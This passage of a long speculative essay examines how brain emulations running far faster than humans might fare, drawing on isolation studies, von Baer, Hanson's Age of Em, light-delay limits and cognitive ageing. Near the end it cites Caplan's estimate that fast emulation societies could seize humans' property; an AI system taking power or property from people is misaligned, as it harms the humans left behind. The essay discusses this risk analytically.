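Comparing rows can rule out a few explanations. The air at Concordia, 3,232 metres up, is thin enough to affect the brain, but the crew at Neumayer III, which is at sea level, also lost volume in the hippocampus, so thin air can't be the whole cause. Weightlessness can't be the whole cause either. *Hippocampal Volumetric Changes in Astronauts Following a Mission* (Batool, Jaswal and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller hippocampus in 17 astronauts after six months in orbit, and it now seems isolation could account for part of that.

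Lack of daylight probably explains much, but not all, of the trouble with sleep. The six men in Moscow lived under the same lamps and timetable, yet four kept a 24-hour day while one drifted to a 25-hour day.

Monotony is much harder to separate from isolation, because meeting nobody new almost by definition makes life less varied. *Brains in space* lists monotony and boredom alongside isolation among the stresses that lead to low mood, quarrels and mistakes. The Mars-500 crew rated their workload highest in the first quarter of the mission and lower afterwards, and Basner and colleagues worried more about boredom than overwork. Scans of the crew after the 520 days showed changes in the white matter near one region involved in understanding other people. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* attributes these changes to cramped and unstimulating surroundings rather than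 to missing friends, although no experiment has separated the two causes.

An experiment could give each person in one group a large, bright and varied place to live but no company, and each person in a second group a cramped, dull place with plenty of visitors. The first group's situation would resemble that of a lone emulation in a good virtual world. Researchers seem unlikely to get permission to run the experiment for a year.

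Coercion may matter as much as any of these. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people with little to see, hear or do, including prisoners, intensive-care patients and astronauts. It links long deprivation to anxiety, depression, a feeling that the world is unreal, and sometimes hallucinations. The harm depends heavily on how long the deprivation lasts, how vulnerable the person is and whether they chose it. Volunteers who spend an hour or so in a deprivation tank like Myers's, floating in salt water in darkness and silence, tend to come out calmer, with lower levels of stress hormones.

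Unlike a volunteer in a flotation tank, a prisoner in solitary confinement didn't choose isolation, doesn't control when it ends, stays far longer, and may well have been unwell or in danger beforehand. Evidence of harm to prisoners is therefore poor evidence about the effects of solitude itself, but it is more relevant to an emulation whose employer controls her speed. Marazziti and colleagues drew on a very mixed set of studies, many of them in mice, and didn't rate their quality, so their list of factors that matter is more useful than any estimate of how much those factors matter.

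### Alone or in company

Comparing people cut off alone with people cut off in groups can only be rough, because nobody has randomly assigned people to spend months in either condition. The comparison is still useful because a group cut off together is the closest real case to an emulation whose companions have been sped up with her.

Company helps with the craving for other people, which sets in fast. In one experiment that Marazziti and colleagues describe, 40 healthy adults spent ten hours alone and, separately, ten hours without food. After the hours alone, a reward region deep in the brain responded to pictures of people much as it responded to pictures of food after the fast. At k = 1,000, ten subjective hours pass in 36 clock seconds. If Tom put the phone down to answer his door, the woman could be as hungry for company as those volunteers by the time he came back. If she had a friend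 running at her own speed, she would not have to wait for Tom to have company.

Companions also sometimes keep each other on a common schedule. Mogilever and colleagues mention seven women who lived in a cave for two weeks and slept in two tents. Those who shared a tent slept and woke at the same times. According to *Timeless spaces*, scientists who studied body clocks in the 1970s and 1980s often ranked such social cues among the most important. But when two men spent 32 days underground in 1938 trying to live on a 28-hour day, only one managed it, while the other kept to 24 hours despite his colleague's company.

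Other problems seem to persist even in good company. The Deep Time group undercounted their 40 days by about ten, much as a person alone might have. Antarctic crews lost brain volume while living with other people. Each member of the Mars-500 crew had five companions, yet one was low for most of 17 months and another could not sleep. Company also doesn't replace particular people, so a man who misses his daughter will go on missing her however well he gets on with his crewmates.

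People isolated in groups can also come into conflict. In a simulated space mission in Moscow before Mars-500, which brought together several groups that had not trained with each other, one man walked out on day 63, probably after a conflict at a New Year's party. The Mars-500 crew had trained together and reported only eight conflicts in 520 days. Space agencies choose such crews carefully. If someone copied a random family, sped up the copies and confined them to a virtual house, the copies would probably get along worse.

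The length of the stay also complicates the comparison. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* notes that an earlier Mars-500 crew, confined for only 105 days, showed no change in stress hormones, sleep or how stressed they felt. Marazziti and colleagues report that levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose over 520 days. If company mainly delays the harm, short studies of groups will overstate its benefit. But the crew who stayed 520 days mostly reported feeling well, and on balance the evidence suggests that company prevents much of the misery rather than only postponing it. A fast emulation whose friends also run fast should do better than one alone, though probably not as well as she would have done at home.

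### What a virtual world would change

A good virtual world could remove most of the hardships in these studies. It could give an isolated emulation a warm house, a sunrise every 24 subjective hours, a coastline to explore and any book ever written. If cold, darkness and dull surroundings caused much of the harm in caves and polar stations, she would suffer less in a year than those studies suggest. Her experience might be closer to Flamini's than to Siffre's.

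On the other hand, the studies are short. At k = 1,000, the Mars-500 crew's 520 days would pass in twelve and a half clock hours, and all of Deep Time in just under an hour. The woman's nineteen years are more than thirteen times as long as Mars-500. Nearly everyone in these studies knew roughly when they would get out, and most had passed medical and psychological checks before they went in. They could also expect to go home to people who had lived through the same months. So the studies probably overstate the harm per year for an emulation in a pleasant world, and they certainly cover too few years. No one can say which error is larger, so any figure for how many subjective years she could stand is a guess.

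The studies are more useful for explaining a lone fast emulation's symptoms, if she develops any. Low mood, bad sleep, irritation with outsiders and a poor sense of time all occur in isolated people whose brains run at k = 1, so the same symptoms in her would not be evidence that speed had harmed her directly. The studies can't show that speed has no direct effect, since nobody in them was sped up. That claim still depends on Hutter's argument and its assumptions.

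An operator could in principle make the exact comparison that caves and space simulators only approximate, by leaving a copy of the woman at k = 1 in the same virtual house and slowing Tom down a thousandfold instead. If she became as irritable as the fast version, the cause would be her isolation, not her speed. But one week of Tom's life would then take nineteen years for everyone else. The operator could shorten the wait by speeding up the whole experiment, but that would assume that speed makes no difference, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

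## Companions sped up while nature is not: von Baer's short lives and Hanson's emulation cities

If the woman at k = 1,000 had friends who ran at her speed, she could talk to them normally and grow older with them, and only the physical world would lag behind. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer imagined a society like this in an 1860 speech to entomologists in St Petersburg, when he asked how nature would look to people whose whole lives lasted a month.

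### People who live for a month

Von Baer thought that a mind measures time by its own impressions. He estimated that people need between a tenth and a sixth of a second to notice something, so they have six to ten distinct impressions per second. He suspected that this rate differs between animals, and that a rabbit, whose heart beats nearly four times as fast as an ox's, experiences considerably more in an hour than the ox does.

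Von Baer then imagined human life cut to a thousandth of its length. Eighty years are 29,200 days, so a very old person would be 29 days old. The pulse and the senses would also work a thousand times as fast, so a life would hold as much experience as before. People could easily follow a musket ball in flight. Someone born at new moon would remember the moon as a thin crescent in childhood and a full disc in middle age. When it vanished, they might conclude that the nights would stay dark for ever. These people could learn about winter only from their ancestors' writings. He expected them to doubt stories of solid water and leafless trees, much as people in his own day doubted that ice had once covered Europe.

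A second thousandfold cut leaves a life of about 42 minutes. A philosopher born at six o'clock on a summer evening would tell his grandchildren that the sun had been sinking and the air cooling for as long as he could remember, and would predict the end of the world within a generation or two. He would never see a plant grow, and he would have to infer that animals move, as we infer that the stars do. Von Baer thought nature would seem bleak and boring to such a person, and only other people would seem truly alive.

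This speedup is shared, because other people still seem alive. The grandchildren hear the old man's prophecy at a normal pace. Everyone also lives as many subjective years as before, which rules out any effect of a longer or shorter subjective life. Only nature looks different, but von Baer argued that it would look different in kind, since fast people would not see it change and little in it would seem permanent to slow people. For people slowed a thousandfold, a year would pass in under nine subjective hours, and the sun would cross the sky in about a minute, trailing a fiery tail.

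Von Baer probably exaggerated the ignorance of his month-long people. For someone born in July, a hundred days after the snow melted, the last winter ended about 270 of their years ago. That is as far back as the 1750s are for us, and we accept accounts of the weather then. An event as remote to them as the end of the last ice age is to us would have happened about twelve clock years ago. Their mistakes about the moon and the sun come from a lack of records, and any fast society that could write would soon correct them.

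Food would be a much worse problem. Spring wheat takes about four months to ripen, which is more than 300 years at k = 1,000. Only the sowers' descendants, at least ten generations later, would eat the bread.

### William James and the length of the present

William James retold the story in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). In his version, people notice 10,000 events in a second instead of barely ten, live less than a month, and believe in summer as we believe in the heat of the Carboniferous era. This comparison is even more exaggerated than von Baer's, since the Carboniferous ended about 300 million years ago.

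James also had a theory of what would have to change in the brain. He held that the traces of recent impressions overlap as they fade, so we directly feel a short stretch of time as "now". This stretch, which he called the specious present, distinctly covers at most about a dozen seconds. For a mind at k = 10 to have a present that feels as long as ours, it would have to notice ten stages of an event where we notice one, and its traces would have to fade ten times as fast. If only the fading sped up, the present would shrink and the person would lose track of what was happening. James said something like this happened to him when he was extremely tired. In an emulation, it would be another case of the uneven speedup that worried Myers.

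He thought hashish might produce the balanced version. A smoker begins a sentence, and by the end of it the beginning already seems long past. But the smoker still speaks at ordinary speed, and so does everyone else. At k = 10, a present of twelve subjective seconds holds only 1.2 clock seconds of an ordinary-speed friend's speech, or about three words, so the listener would have to recall the start of each sentence deliberately. With the listener's speed unchanged, an equally fast friend would fit about thirty words into that present, as friends do now.

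### Why speeds would cluster

Robin Hanson's society of emulations is the most detailed modern picture of a shared speedup. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he puts the typical emulation's speed at 1,000 times human speed and its useful career at perhaps a subjective century. In his 2012 Singularity Summit talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he predicted that emulations would gather at a few common speeds because they would want to match the people they work and socialise with. He later suggested that neighbouring speeds would differ by a factor of about eight.

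A rough calculation shows why they would want to. Suppose a person can talk comfortably only with people whose speed is within about 10% of their own, and that emulations are spread evenly from k = 1 to k = 1,000,000, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Each person could then talk comfortably with about one in 70 of the others. If everyone instead chose one of seven standard speeds, each eight times the last, and the groups were equally large, each person could talk with one in seven. Nobody would have to enforce the standards, because anyone between two of them would gain company by moving to the nearer one.

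Some differences in speed would remain because jobs differ. A mind that controls a small, quick machine must run faster than one that steers a supertanker. Speed would also let one manager do the work of many. Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which every manager supervises four others. The top three layers contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings and still struggle to coordinate the firm. He would replace all of them with one manager who runs 21 times as fast as the staff and needs far fewer meetings.

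It isn't obvious why the staff shouldn't speed up too. Sixteen workers at sixteen times the speed do as much work as 256 at the original speed, and the firm would store 21 brains instead of 321. That matters if memory is expensive, as it was on djbinder's data-centre machine. Hanson can answer that faster people need to be physically closer to those they talk to, and so need more expensive sites. Some firms would also need 256 people with different skills. But if memory is the main cost, Hanson's picture probably has too many slow workers.

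The boss who runs fast could be rather lonely. Suppose she lives through 21 subjective days per clock day, and in that time meets each of her 64 line managers for half a subjective hour. The managers speed up to join her, so each is away for less than a minute and a half of clock time. The meetings take up 32 of her subjective hours, or about an hour and a half per subjective day. For company the rest of the time, she needs friends outside the firm who run at her speed. Without them, she would spend most of her time alone even in a society of fast people.

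### Speed and status

Hanson expects faster emulations to be the upper class. They would tend to be bosses, to be richer and subjectively older, and to occupy the best sites. They would also tend to win arguments, because an emulation running eight times as fast as its opponent has sixteen subjective seconds to think of a reply when the opponent pauses for two.

Hanson thinks that emulations would show off more with clever speech than with fast speech, because anybody with money can buy speed. Speed alone might therefore not impress anyone for long, which counts against Henson's prediction that courtship would drive everyone to run as fast as the hardware allows.

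Differences in rank could easily make a slow person resentful or a fast person arrogant, and an observer might mistake the arrogance for an effect of fast thinking. But if everybody became eight times as fast, the ranks would stay the same. People gain status from being faster than somebody else, so any change of character that comes with it is due to their relation to others.

Promotion would also distance people from their old colleagues, as emigration does. A woman who moves up one standard speed lives eight years for each year her old colleagues live. A colleague who writes to her every day now seems to her to write every eight days, and a ten-second answer takes 80 seconds for her. The effect is milder than it was for her and Tom at k = 1,000, but it would happen to ordinary people in ordinary careers.

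### Speeding up for a conversation

When two emulations run at different speeds, the slow one can move to fast hardware for a while. Suppose Tom also has an emulation, which normally runs at k = 1. If the woman slows down for a two-hour lunch with him, she gives up 83 days she could have lived. If Tom joins her at k = 1,000 instead, the lunch takes 7.2 clock seconds. The computing costs the same either way if cost is proportional to speed, so it usually makes sense for the slow person to speed up.

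Moving Tom to the faster machine may be harder. If his brain's state fills one petabyte, less than djbinder's estimate, a connection carrying a trillion bits per second would take two and a quarter hours to transfer it. He would be paused and notice nothing, but for her the wait would last about three months. The visit would be much easier on hardware that could change his speed without moving him, and Hanson expects that emulations will be able to vary their speed temporarily.

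Speed matching suits an occasional meeting better than a close friendship. To keep his friend company for one hour of each of her days, Tom would have to spend an hour of every clock day at k = 1,000, and in that hour he would live through nearly six weeks. If he then went home to a wife at k = 1, he would have lived about six weeks more than she had since breakfast, and the same gap would separate him from everyone else he knew at her speed.

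Some couples might accept permanently different speeds, which Hanson suggests as one way to cope if employers want more workers of one sex than the other. A wife might run at k = 1,000 and her husband at k = 125, with him speeding up to match her to spend six of every 24 of her hours with her. He lives two and a quarter hours during her other eighteen, so they are together for a quarter of her life but nearly three quarters of his. She might feel neglected and he might feel crowded, though they share the same hours. After twenty years of marriage by her count, he has lived about seven.

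### How far away a fast friend can live

Fast people can all agree to speed up, but light will not speed up with them. In a virtual room, people react to each other's faces and gestures, so a delay becomes noticeable at around a tenth of a subjective second. If that is the longest acceptable round trip, the signal has 0.1/k clock seconds to go there and back. Two people can then be at most

d = c × 0.1 / (2k) = 15,000 km / k

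apart, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

| Speed of both people | Greatest distance | Roughly | Round trip between London and New York, in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 15,000 km | London to Perth | 0.04 seconds |
| k = 16 | 940 km | London to Berlin | 0.6 seconds |
| k = 256 | 59 km | across a large urban region | 10 seconds |
| k = 1,000 | 15 km | across a city | 37 seconds |
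| k = 1,000,000 | 15 m | across a lecture room | 10 hours |
| k = 16,000,000 | 0.9 m | across a desk | 7 days |

These distances agree with Hanson, who gives about 1,000 kilometres for people running 16 times as fast as humans, 60 kilometres at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times. He therefore pictures emulation cities as rings, with the fastest people crowded into the expensive centre and slower ones further out.

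The real limits would be tighter, because light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, which reduces 15 kilometres to ten, and switching equipment adds more delay. But people put up with longer delays on the telephone than face to face. By Henson's standard of two subjective seconds, friends at k = 1,000 could talk by phone across 300 kilometres. Two friends running at the same speed, one in London and one in New York, could not have an ordinary phone call above about k = 54.

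At very high speeds, distance also limits how much company anyone can have. For everybody in a group to meet everybody else at k = 1,000,000, their hardware must fit into a ball about 15 metres across, with a volume of nearly 1,800 cubic metres. If each brain and its cooling took up two cubic metres, the ball would hold just under 900 people. Each doubling of speed divides that number by eight, so at k = 2,000,000 the limit would be about 110. A brain spread over a hall of today's processors would not fit into even the 15-metre ball.

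At k = 1,000, by contrast, a person could meet everyone in a city of millions, which may be one reason to expect typical speeds to settle near that value. Running the whole society as a sealed virtual world wouldn't avoid the limit. The computer could hide every delay by waiting for the slowest message before advancing the simulation, but those waits would cap the speed of the entire world.

Friends could move closer together, because an emulation can travel as data. Tom's three-month transfer would bring him from New York as easily as from next door. Physical travel would be too slow to be practical. A van ride across a city that takes eighteen clock minutes would last twelve and a half days for an emulation at k = 1,000. Hanson expects people at that speed to make almost everything locally and to have very little interest in space.

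### Bodies to match

Sandberg's point that small devices respond faster also applies to the bodies of emulations. Hanson notes that people's quickest reactions take about a tenth of a second and that their limbs can't swing back and forth much more than ten times a second, so the brain is about as fast as the body needs. A limb half as long can swing about twice as fast. A mind at k = 16 would therefore suit a body about ten centimetres tall, one at k = 256 a body about seven millimetres tall, and one at k = 1,000 a body a millimetre or two tall.

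In such a body, she could wave her arms and walk at what felt like a normal pace, but the rest of nature would still seem wrong. If she dropped a tiny cup from 0.8 millimetres, which is table height for her, it would take 13 subjective seconds to land, ignoring air resistance, compared with the 0.4 seconds she was used to. The drop is a thousand times shorter, but the time to fall shrinks only with the square root of the distance, by a factor of about 32. Wind would be a bigger problem, because its push depends on a body's surface area, while weight depends on volume. A body a thousand times shorter has a thousand times as much surface relative to its weight, so a light breeze could carry her off.

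Most of Hanson's emulations would never face this. He guesses that about 80% of their work would be office work at virtual desks, and that they would also spend most of their leisure in virtual reality. In virtual reality, cups could fall at a speed that looked normal to them. Only those who looked out at the physical world would see von Baer's frozen landscape, and life for the rest would be close to Hutter's uniform speedup.

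### What fast companions would and would not cure

A shared speedup helps most with isolation. The woman would have people to talk to, argue with and marry, and they would notice if she became odd. The Mars-500 crew had only five companions each, while an emulation at k = 1,000 might have millions within range. Under Hanson's plan for keeping friends together, employers would copy whole teams of a hundred or a thousand people, including their friends and lovers, and later retire them together at a thousandth of their former speed.

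Leisure could still separate them. Hanson would run time off very fast, so that a worker could take a full day's holiday and be back at her desk after two minutes of her colleagues' time. If they work at k = 1,000, she spends her day off 720 times faster, at k = 720,000. Anyone joining her in a virtual room must then have hardware within about 21 metres of hers, so she would have to holiday with her teammates or alone.

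News also improves if fast people make it. A city of emulations at k = 1,000 would have its own scandals, elections and football results, enough for a local newspaper to fill its pages every subjective day. A six-week election campaign there would take one clock hour. Tom, who had seemed so slow with his news, would now find the story over before he finished reading about it. His own newspaper would still give her about 55 stories a year. The weather would hardly be news, since a six-hour storm would last more than eight subjective months.

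A sped-up society would still have to wait for physical processes, but everyone would wait together, so people would expect slow deliveries and plan around them. Small machines could do some of the work quickly, for the same reason that small limbs swing quickly, but they would not make wheat ripen or most chemical reactions run any faster.

The length of the waits would depend partly on how fast the physical economy grew. Hanson thinks it could double every month, or even faster, instead of roughly every fifteen years as now. To people at k = 1,000, a month would feel like 83 years, so even this growth would seem slow. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* for Econlib in 2016, calls the argument for monthly doubling astoundingly weak. He argues that zoning rules and scarce land and materials would slow growth, and that biological humans, working at their usual pace, would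 have to do any crucial task that emulations did badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present rate of growth.

If Caplan's objection is right, the fast society would be much worse off. With growth at twice the present rate, the economy would double about every seven and a half years, or 7,500 subjective years at k = 1,000. Novels, theorems and fashions could change as quickly as ever, but buildings and machines would hardly improve in anyone's lifetime. The inhabitants would see their surroundings as almost unchanging, much as von Baer's people who live for only a month would see trees as motionless.

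Caplan also doubts that arguments from ordinary human social life apply to this society. Employers would copy very few people, and he thinks they would choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson agrees that employers would be this selective but expects them to favour people who are extraverted, agreeable and often married. Either way, a city of contented emulations would be poor evidence that an ordinary person could be happy there, because employers might have picked cheerful people to copy.

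The people left behind are hardest to replace. If Tom lets somebody copy his brain, a sped-up friend can have a fast Tom who remembers their Sunday lunches, and that may well be enough for the friendship. If he refuses, she will wait just as long for his replies, however many other fast companions she has. Copying a whole team preserves only the friendships within it. If each of a hundred teammates has ten close ties, three of them to other members, the team leaves 700 close ties behind. The employer could copy those people too, but they would leave behind parents and friends of their own.

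Over time, the whole fast society would lose touch with the slow one. In a single clock year it would go through a thousand years of history, and most of its members would never have known a biological human. Hanson hopes that social ties and shared laws would keep emulations from taking humans' property. Caplan points out in his review that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance over one human year would be around 40%. Even if the emulations who knew Tom were fond of him, he might be in some danger from their descendants.

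The woman herself would feel the loss much sooner. Suppose she has a five-year-old daughter who stays at k = 1. However many friends the woman makes in the city, she experiences 2.7 years between the girl's first day at school and the second, and 13,000 years during the thirteen it takes the girl to grow up.

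## A century of subjective life: change from long experience or from speed

Thirteen thousand years is far longer than Hanson expects any emulation to stay useful. He told MIT IDE that after about a subjective century of useful work, an emulation would have to retire to a slower speed. But the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* puts peak productivity at an age between 50 and a few centuries, and in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he recalls guessing that fresh scans of young humans would have to replace emulations after a few subjective centuries. These are guesses, and nobody has studied a human mind much older than 120.

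At k = 1,000, an emulation lives a subjective century in about 37 clock days. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, says that emulations that run faster would mentally age faster. That is true by the calendar, but the emulation still experiences a full hundred years, whatever its speed.

### Why Hanson expects old minds to stiffen

Hanson's reason is that complex systems which adapt to their circumstances become harder to adapt again, and speed plays no part in it. Programmers struggle to change software that others have modified many times, and old firms struggle with new kinds of product. A machine-learning system trained for one domain usually learns a very different one less easily. He sees the same pattern in people, who reason less nimbly as they age but know more.

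*Why Does Software Rot?* divides a system into content, which is easy to change without disturbing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. Suppose a basic rule of accounting changes, and an accountant has to spend an hour rechecking each habit that depends on it. After a year of work she might have 50 such habits, and rechecking them would take little more than a working week. After a century she might have 5,000, which would take two and a half working years.

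In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire offers Linux as a counterexample. Over 14,000 programmers have contributed to its core, which has more than 20 million lines of code, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original, which was written for one kind of PC. It stays manageable because its parts are separate, so if the sound fails, a programmer can look at a few thousand lines and ignore the rest. Lemire thinks brains also have fairly separate parts, and he expects older artificial minds to be better than younger ones at most things.

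Hanson replies that systems like Linux last because their core architecture suits a stable problem, and that programmers have to start again when the problem changes enough. If he is right, an emulation in a stable job might last much longer than a century. Linux also has thousands of people who can read and rewrite it, whereas Hanson assumes that engineers would understand emulated brains too poorly to reorganise them.

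Hanson admits one clear exception to his rule. Some generalist species have kept adapting for eons without becoming rigid, though he suspects that this flexibility has serious evolutionary drawbacks. The exception gives little reason to expect an old emulation to stay flexible, because a species renews itself by replacing its members. Hanson expects employers to replace old emulations in the same way.

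### The same century at two speeds

Suppose a mind's flexibility, F, falls by a constant proportion, a, for each subjective year s. Then

F = e^(−as), and since s = kt, F = e^(−akt),

where t is clock time in years. If flexibility halves every fifty subjective years (an invented rate), a quarter remains after a hundred. At k = 1 this takes a century, and at k = 1,000 it takes 37 days. At the same subjective age, the two minds are equally stiff.

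The comparison isolates the effect of speed only if both copies of the woman have the same experiences, as they would under uniform speedup. If one spent her century among wars and inventions while the other reread old newspapers, they would end up different because of what they had lived through, not because of their speed.

Speed does change how soon other people see the result. By their sixth Sunday lunch, Tom's friend is 96 years older. Tom sees a lifetime's change of character in five weeks and could easily mistake it for an illness or a fault in the machine.

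Wear that depends on physical time would affect the fast copy less. If faults appear in the computer's memory at a steady rate and nobody repairs them, a copy run at k = 1 accumulates a thousand times as many over a subjective century as a copy run at k = 1,000.

How long a stiff mind stays useful depends on how fast its job changes. Hanson expects emulations slower than k = 1,000 to see their jobs change before their careers end. If the economy doubles every clock month, it doubles about twelve times during a career of one subjective century at k = 100, but only about once at k = 1,000. Two equally stiff minds could therefore have very different careers. The stiffness is an effect of duration, but losing a job to a changing world or a younger rival is partly an effect of the mind's relation to the world.

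### What happens to minds over an ordinary lifetime

Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as abstract reasoning, memory and mental speed, from crystallised ones, which *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes as knowledge and skills people acquire from their surroundings. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 1,660 American adults who took the latest Wechsler intelligence test. They adjusted for education and scored everyone against people aged 25 to 34, whose average is about 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

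| Age | Reasoning about new problems | Verbal knowledge and reasoning | Working memory | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 101.2 | 100.9 | 99.3 | 103.5 |
| 45–54 | 95.0 | 103.7 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| 70–74 | 85.0 | 100.9 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| 75–79 | 84.5 | 103.5 | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| 85–90 | 78.1 | 94.1 | 83.5 | 73.2 |

Reasoning about new problems falls by more than a standard deviation between the early twenties and the early seventies, while verbal ability hardly changes. These figures come from different people tested in the same period, so some of the gap may reflect when they grew up. But Winter and colleagues note that studies following the same generations over time find similar declines.

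A lower fluid intelligence score does not necessarily make someone worse at a job. Age is a poor predictor of workers' performance, partly because older workers know more, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Cognitive Aging Not a Barrier to Working Longer*. *Worried about turning 60?* (Gignac, 2025) describes a study in which overall psychological functioning, including personality, peaked between 55 and 60. Gignac's co-author Marcin Zajenkowski says in Science in Poland's *Human intelligence peaks between 55 and 60 years of age* that mental flexibility declined with age, but people got better at abandoning a project when they knew it no longer made sense.

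Personality also changes with age, mostly for the better. *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms* reports that average neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, fell from 2.69 in young adults to 2.17 in older ones, while conscientiousness rose from 3.45 to 4.11. Age explained about 11% of the variation in neuroticism and 24% in conscientiousness, so many older people are still anxious. *Personality and cognition across the lifespan* (Najström, Almkvist and Lindau, 2026) also found more neuroticism in adults under 50 than in older ones, in a sample of 191.

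If the woman follows this trend, nineteen subjective years should make her calmer, and that could hide some of the harm of running faster than her surroundings. Suppose age alone lowers her irritability from 2 to 1, and slow friends and surroundings then raise it by four points, to 5. A comparison with her younger self would show an increase of only three points.

### Old tissue and long experience

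People's brain tissue ages as they gain experience, so these figures cannot show whether ageing or experience causes the changes. *Whole Brain Size and General Mental Ability* quotes David Wechsler, who devised the original test, as arguing that mental decline is part of general physical ageing because mental and physical abilities fall in parallel. Lemire points to lost neurons, missing hormones and inflammation, and says that a third of people who reach 90 have dementia.

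An emulation can leave all this out. If engineers scanned the woman at 22 and did not program her simulated cells to age, she could live a century with the tissue of a 22-year-old. If they scanned her at 70, she would start with whatever damage she had by then.

In the Wechsler results, scores for reasoning about new problems fall by about 16 points over fifty years. If experience causes all of that decline and the trend continues, she would score about 69 after a subjective century, lower than about 98% of young adults. If ageing tissue causes all of it, she would still score 101. Hanson's limit depends heavily on how much of the decline experience causes, which nobody knows.

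The verbal scores suggest that brain tissue matters a lot late in life. They hold up until the late seventies and then drop by seven points in the next age group. A few more years of reading and conversation seem unlikely to cause that drop.

Some evidence suggests that experience also matters. *Reflections on the Later Stages of Our Careers* (2020) reports the psychologist Dean Simonton's finding that productivity rises, on average, for the first twenty years of a career, so someone who starts at 30 can expect to do their best work around 50. If aging tissue alone set the peak, starting later would not delay it. However, learning a trade can explain the rise without explaining the decline that follows, and only the causes of the decline would limit an emulation's career.

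Long experience could change an emulation's habits, memory and values even if her tissue never aged.

People may settle into habits for ordinary economic reasons. Lemire points out that people gain less from learning new skills once they can live off the ones they have. Suppose retraining costs two years' income and then raises income by a tenth. The retraining would take twenty years to pay for itself, so a 60-year-old worker might sensibly refuse it and look inflexible. An emulation with eighty working years ahead should accept. Some of older workers' rigidity may therefore come from expecting to retire soon, and an emulation would not share it until she neared retirement herself.

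Memory could become crowded, but Lemire doubts that this would slow anyone down much, because a good search does not check every item. A computer can find one entry in a sorted list of a million in about 20 steps, and in a list of ten million in about 24. Crowding could still cause errors, because people confuse similar memories. Someone who has had forty passwords may type the wrong one without any delay. An emulation with a fixed number of synapses might also have to overwrite old memories to store new ones. Engineers could add synapses, but then the mind would differ in its rules as well as its age.

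Values might drift furthest. If people's scores on some measure of their values correlate at 0.8 with their scores ten years earlier, and the drift compounds, the correlation would be about 0.65 after nineteen years and 0.11 after a century. One could then infer very little about her original values from her final ones. This calculation probably overstates the drift, because it leaves out any stable core of character. Hanson also thinks that attitudes change mostly because people adapt to new situations, in which case a century in an unchanging virtual village might alter her values much less than one in a turbulent city.

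Some of this change could be for the better. Hanson expects older emulations to be more trusting, to lie less and to prefer peace to excitement. Particle News' *New analysis finds psychological peak arrives around ages 55 to 60* says that people's moral reasoning can keep improving into their seventies and eighties. Tom might find her a stranger even if she had become a better person.

### Can anyone have the speed without the years?

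A fair objection is that speed and duration would always come together in practice, because people would run fast in order to live more between one outside event and the next. An employer who pays for k = 1,000 wants a year's work by this evening, and whoever does it will have lived through another year by then.

This is true when people run fast until a fixed date. A novelist whose book is due in a month lives through one month at k = 1 and 83 years at k = 1,000, so her speed is the reason she has aged so much. But if the book takes her ten subjective years to write, she is ten years older when she finishes it at either speed. The only difference is that at k = 1,000 she finishes in under four days instead of ten years.

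A similar question arises with cars. A car driven fast for an hour covers more miles than one driven slowly, and may wear more as a result. A mechanic would compare cars with the same mileage to find out whether speed itself had damaged the engine.

Researchers could do the same with copies of one emulation, each in a virtual world running at her own speed.

| | 10 subjective years | 100 subjective years |
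|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 1 clock year | 10 clock years |
| k = 1,000 | 3.7 clock days | 37 clock days |

If only the two copies in the right-hand column became rigid, long experience would be the cause. If only the two in the bottom row did, speed would be the cause. The objection does apply to a survey of emulations who had chosen their own speeds, because nearly all the fast ones would be subjectively old.

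In the society Hanson describes, running fast would often not make a mind old. He expects most workers at any moment to be short-lived copies, which work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire. A firm could train a woman until she was 50, save her, and start a copy from that file every morning. After a thousand mornings the copies would have done a thousand days' work at k = 1,000, and none would be more than a day past 50. But the firm would lose some learning, because no copy would remember what the others had found out.

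### Pausing, slowing down and going back

Each remedy for a troubled fast mind works on different causes.

| Remedy | A direct effect of speed, if there is one | Mismatch with slow friends | Change from long experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause her | Returns when she restarts at the same speed | Skips the waits | Stops, but does not reverse |
| Slow her to k = 1 | Should stop building up | Ends | Continues with each subjective year |
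| Restore an earlier copy | Returns if she runs fast again | Returns if she runs fast again | Goes back to the date of the copy |

Pausing suits someone who is waiting for a letter, but it doesn't make an inflexible mind more flexible, because the mind resumes in exactly the state it was in when it paused. Reason mentions emulations who might store themselves and wake occasionally to see what had happened. They could visit many centuries while ageing only a few weeks, though they would know less about the world each time they woke.

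Slowing to k = 1 lets her talk to Tom again, and a quick improvement would suggest that the mismatch had been upsetting her. A slow recovery would be harder to interpret, because after nineteen years her resentment may continue even once the mismatch is gone.

Retirement in Hanson's scheme is much slower than that. AI Impacts reports his middle guess for the slowest emulations, based on estimates of memory and computing costs, as a ten-billionth of human speed. A retiree would then experience a thousand clock years as about three seconds, and Tom's next forty years as an eighth of a second. She would hardly age, but she would stay as inflexible as she was on the day she stopped work. Running her this slowly is cheap, and how much longer she lives depends mainly on whether the civilisation around her survives.

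Only restoring an earlier copy reverses the effects of long experience. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or every 0.3 clock seconds at k = 1,000. He suggests that a team might restore an earlier copy of a depressed or lovesick member instead of trying to cure them. The method is crude because it also erases everything she has learned since the copy was made. If loneliness at k = 1,000 made her depressed, it would probably do so again once she ran alone at that speed again.

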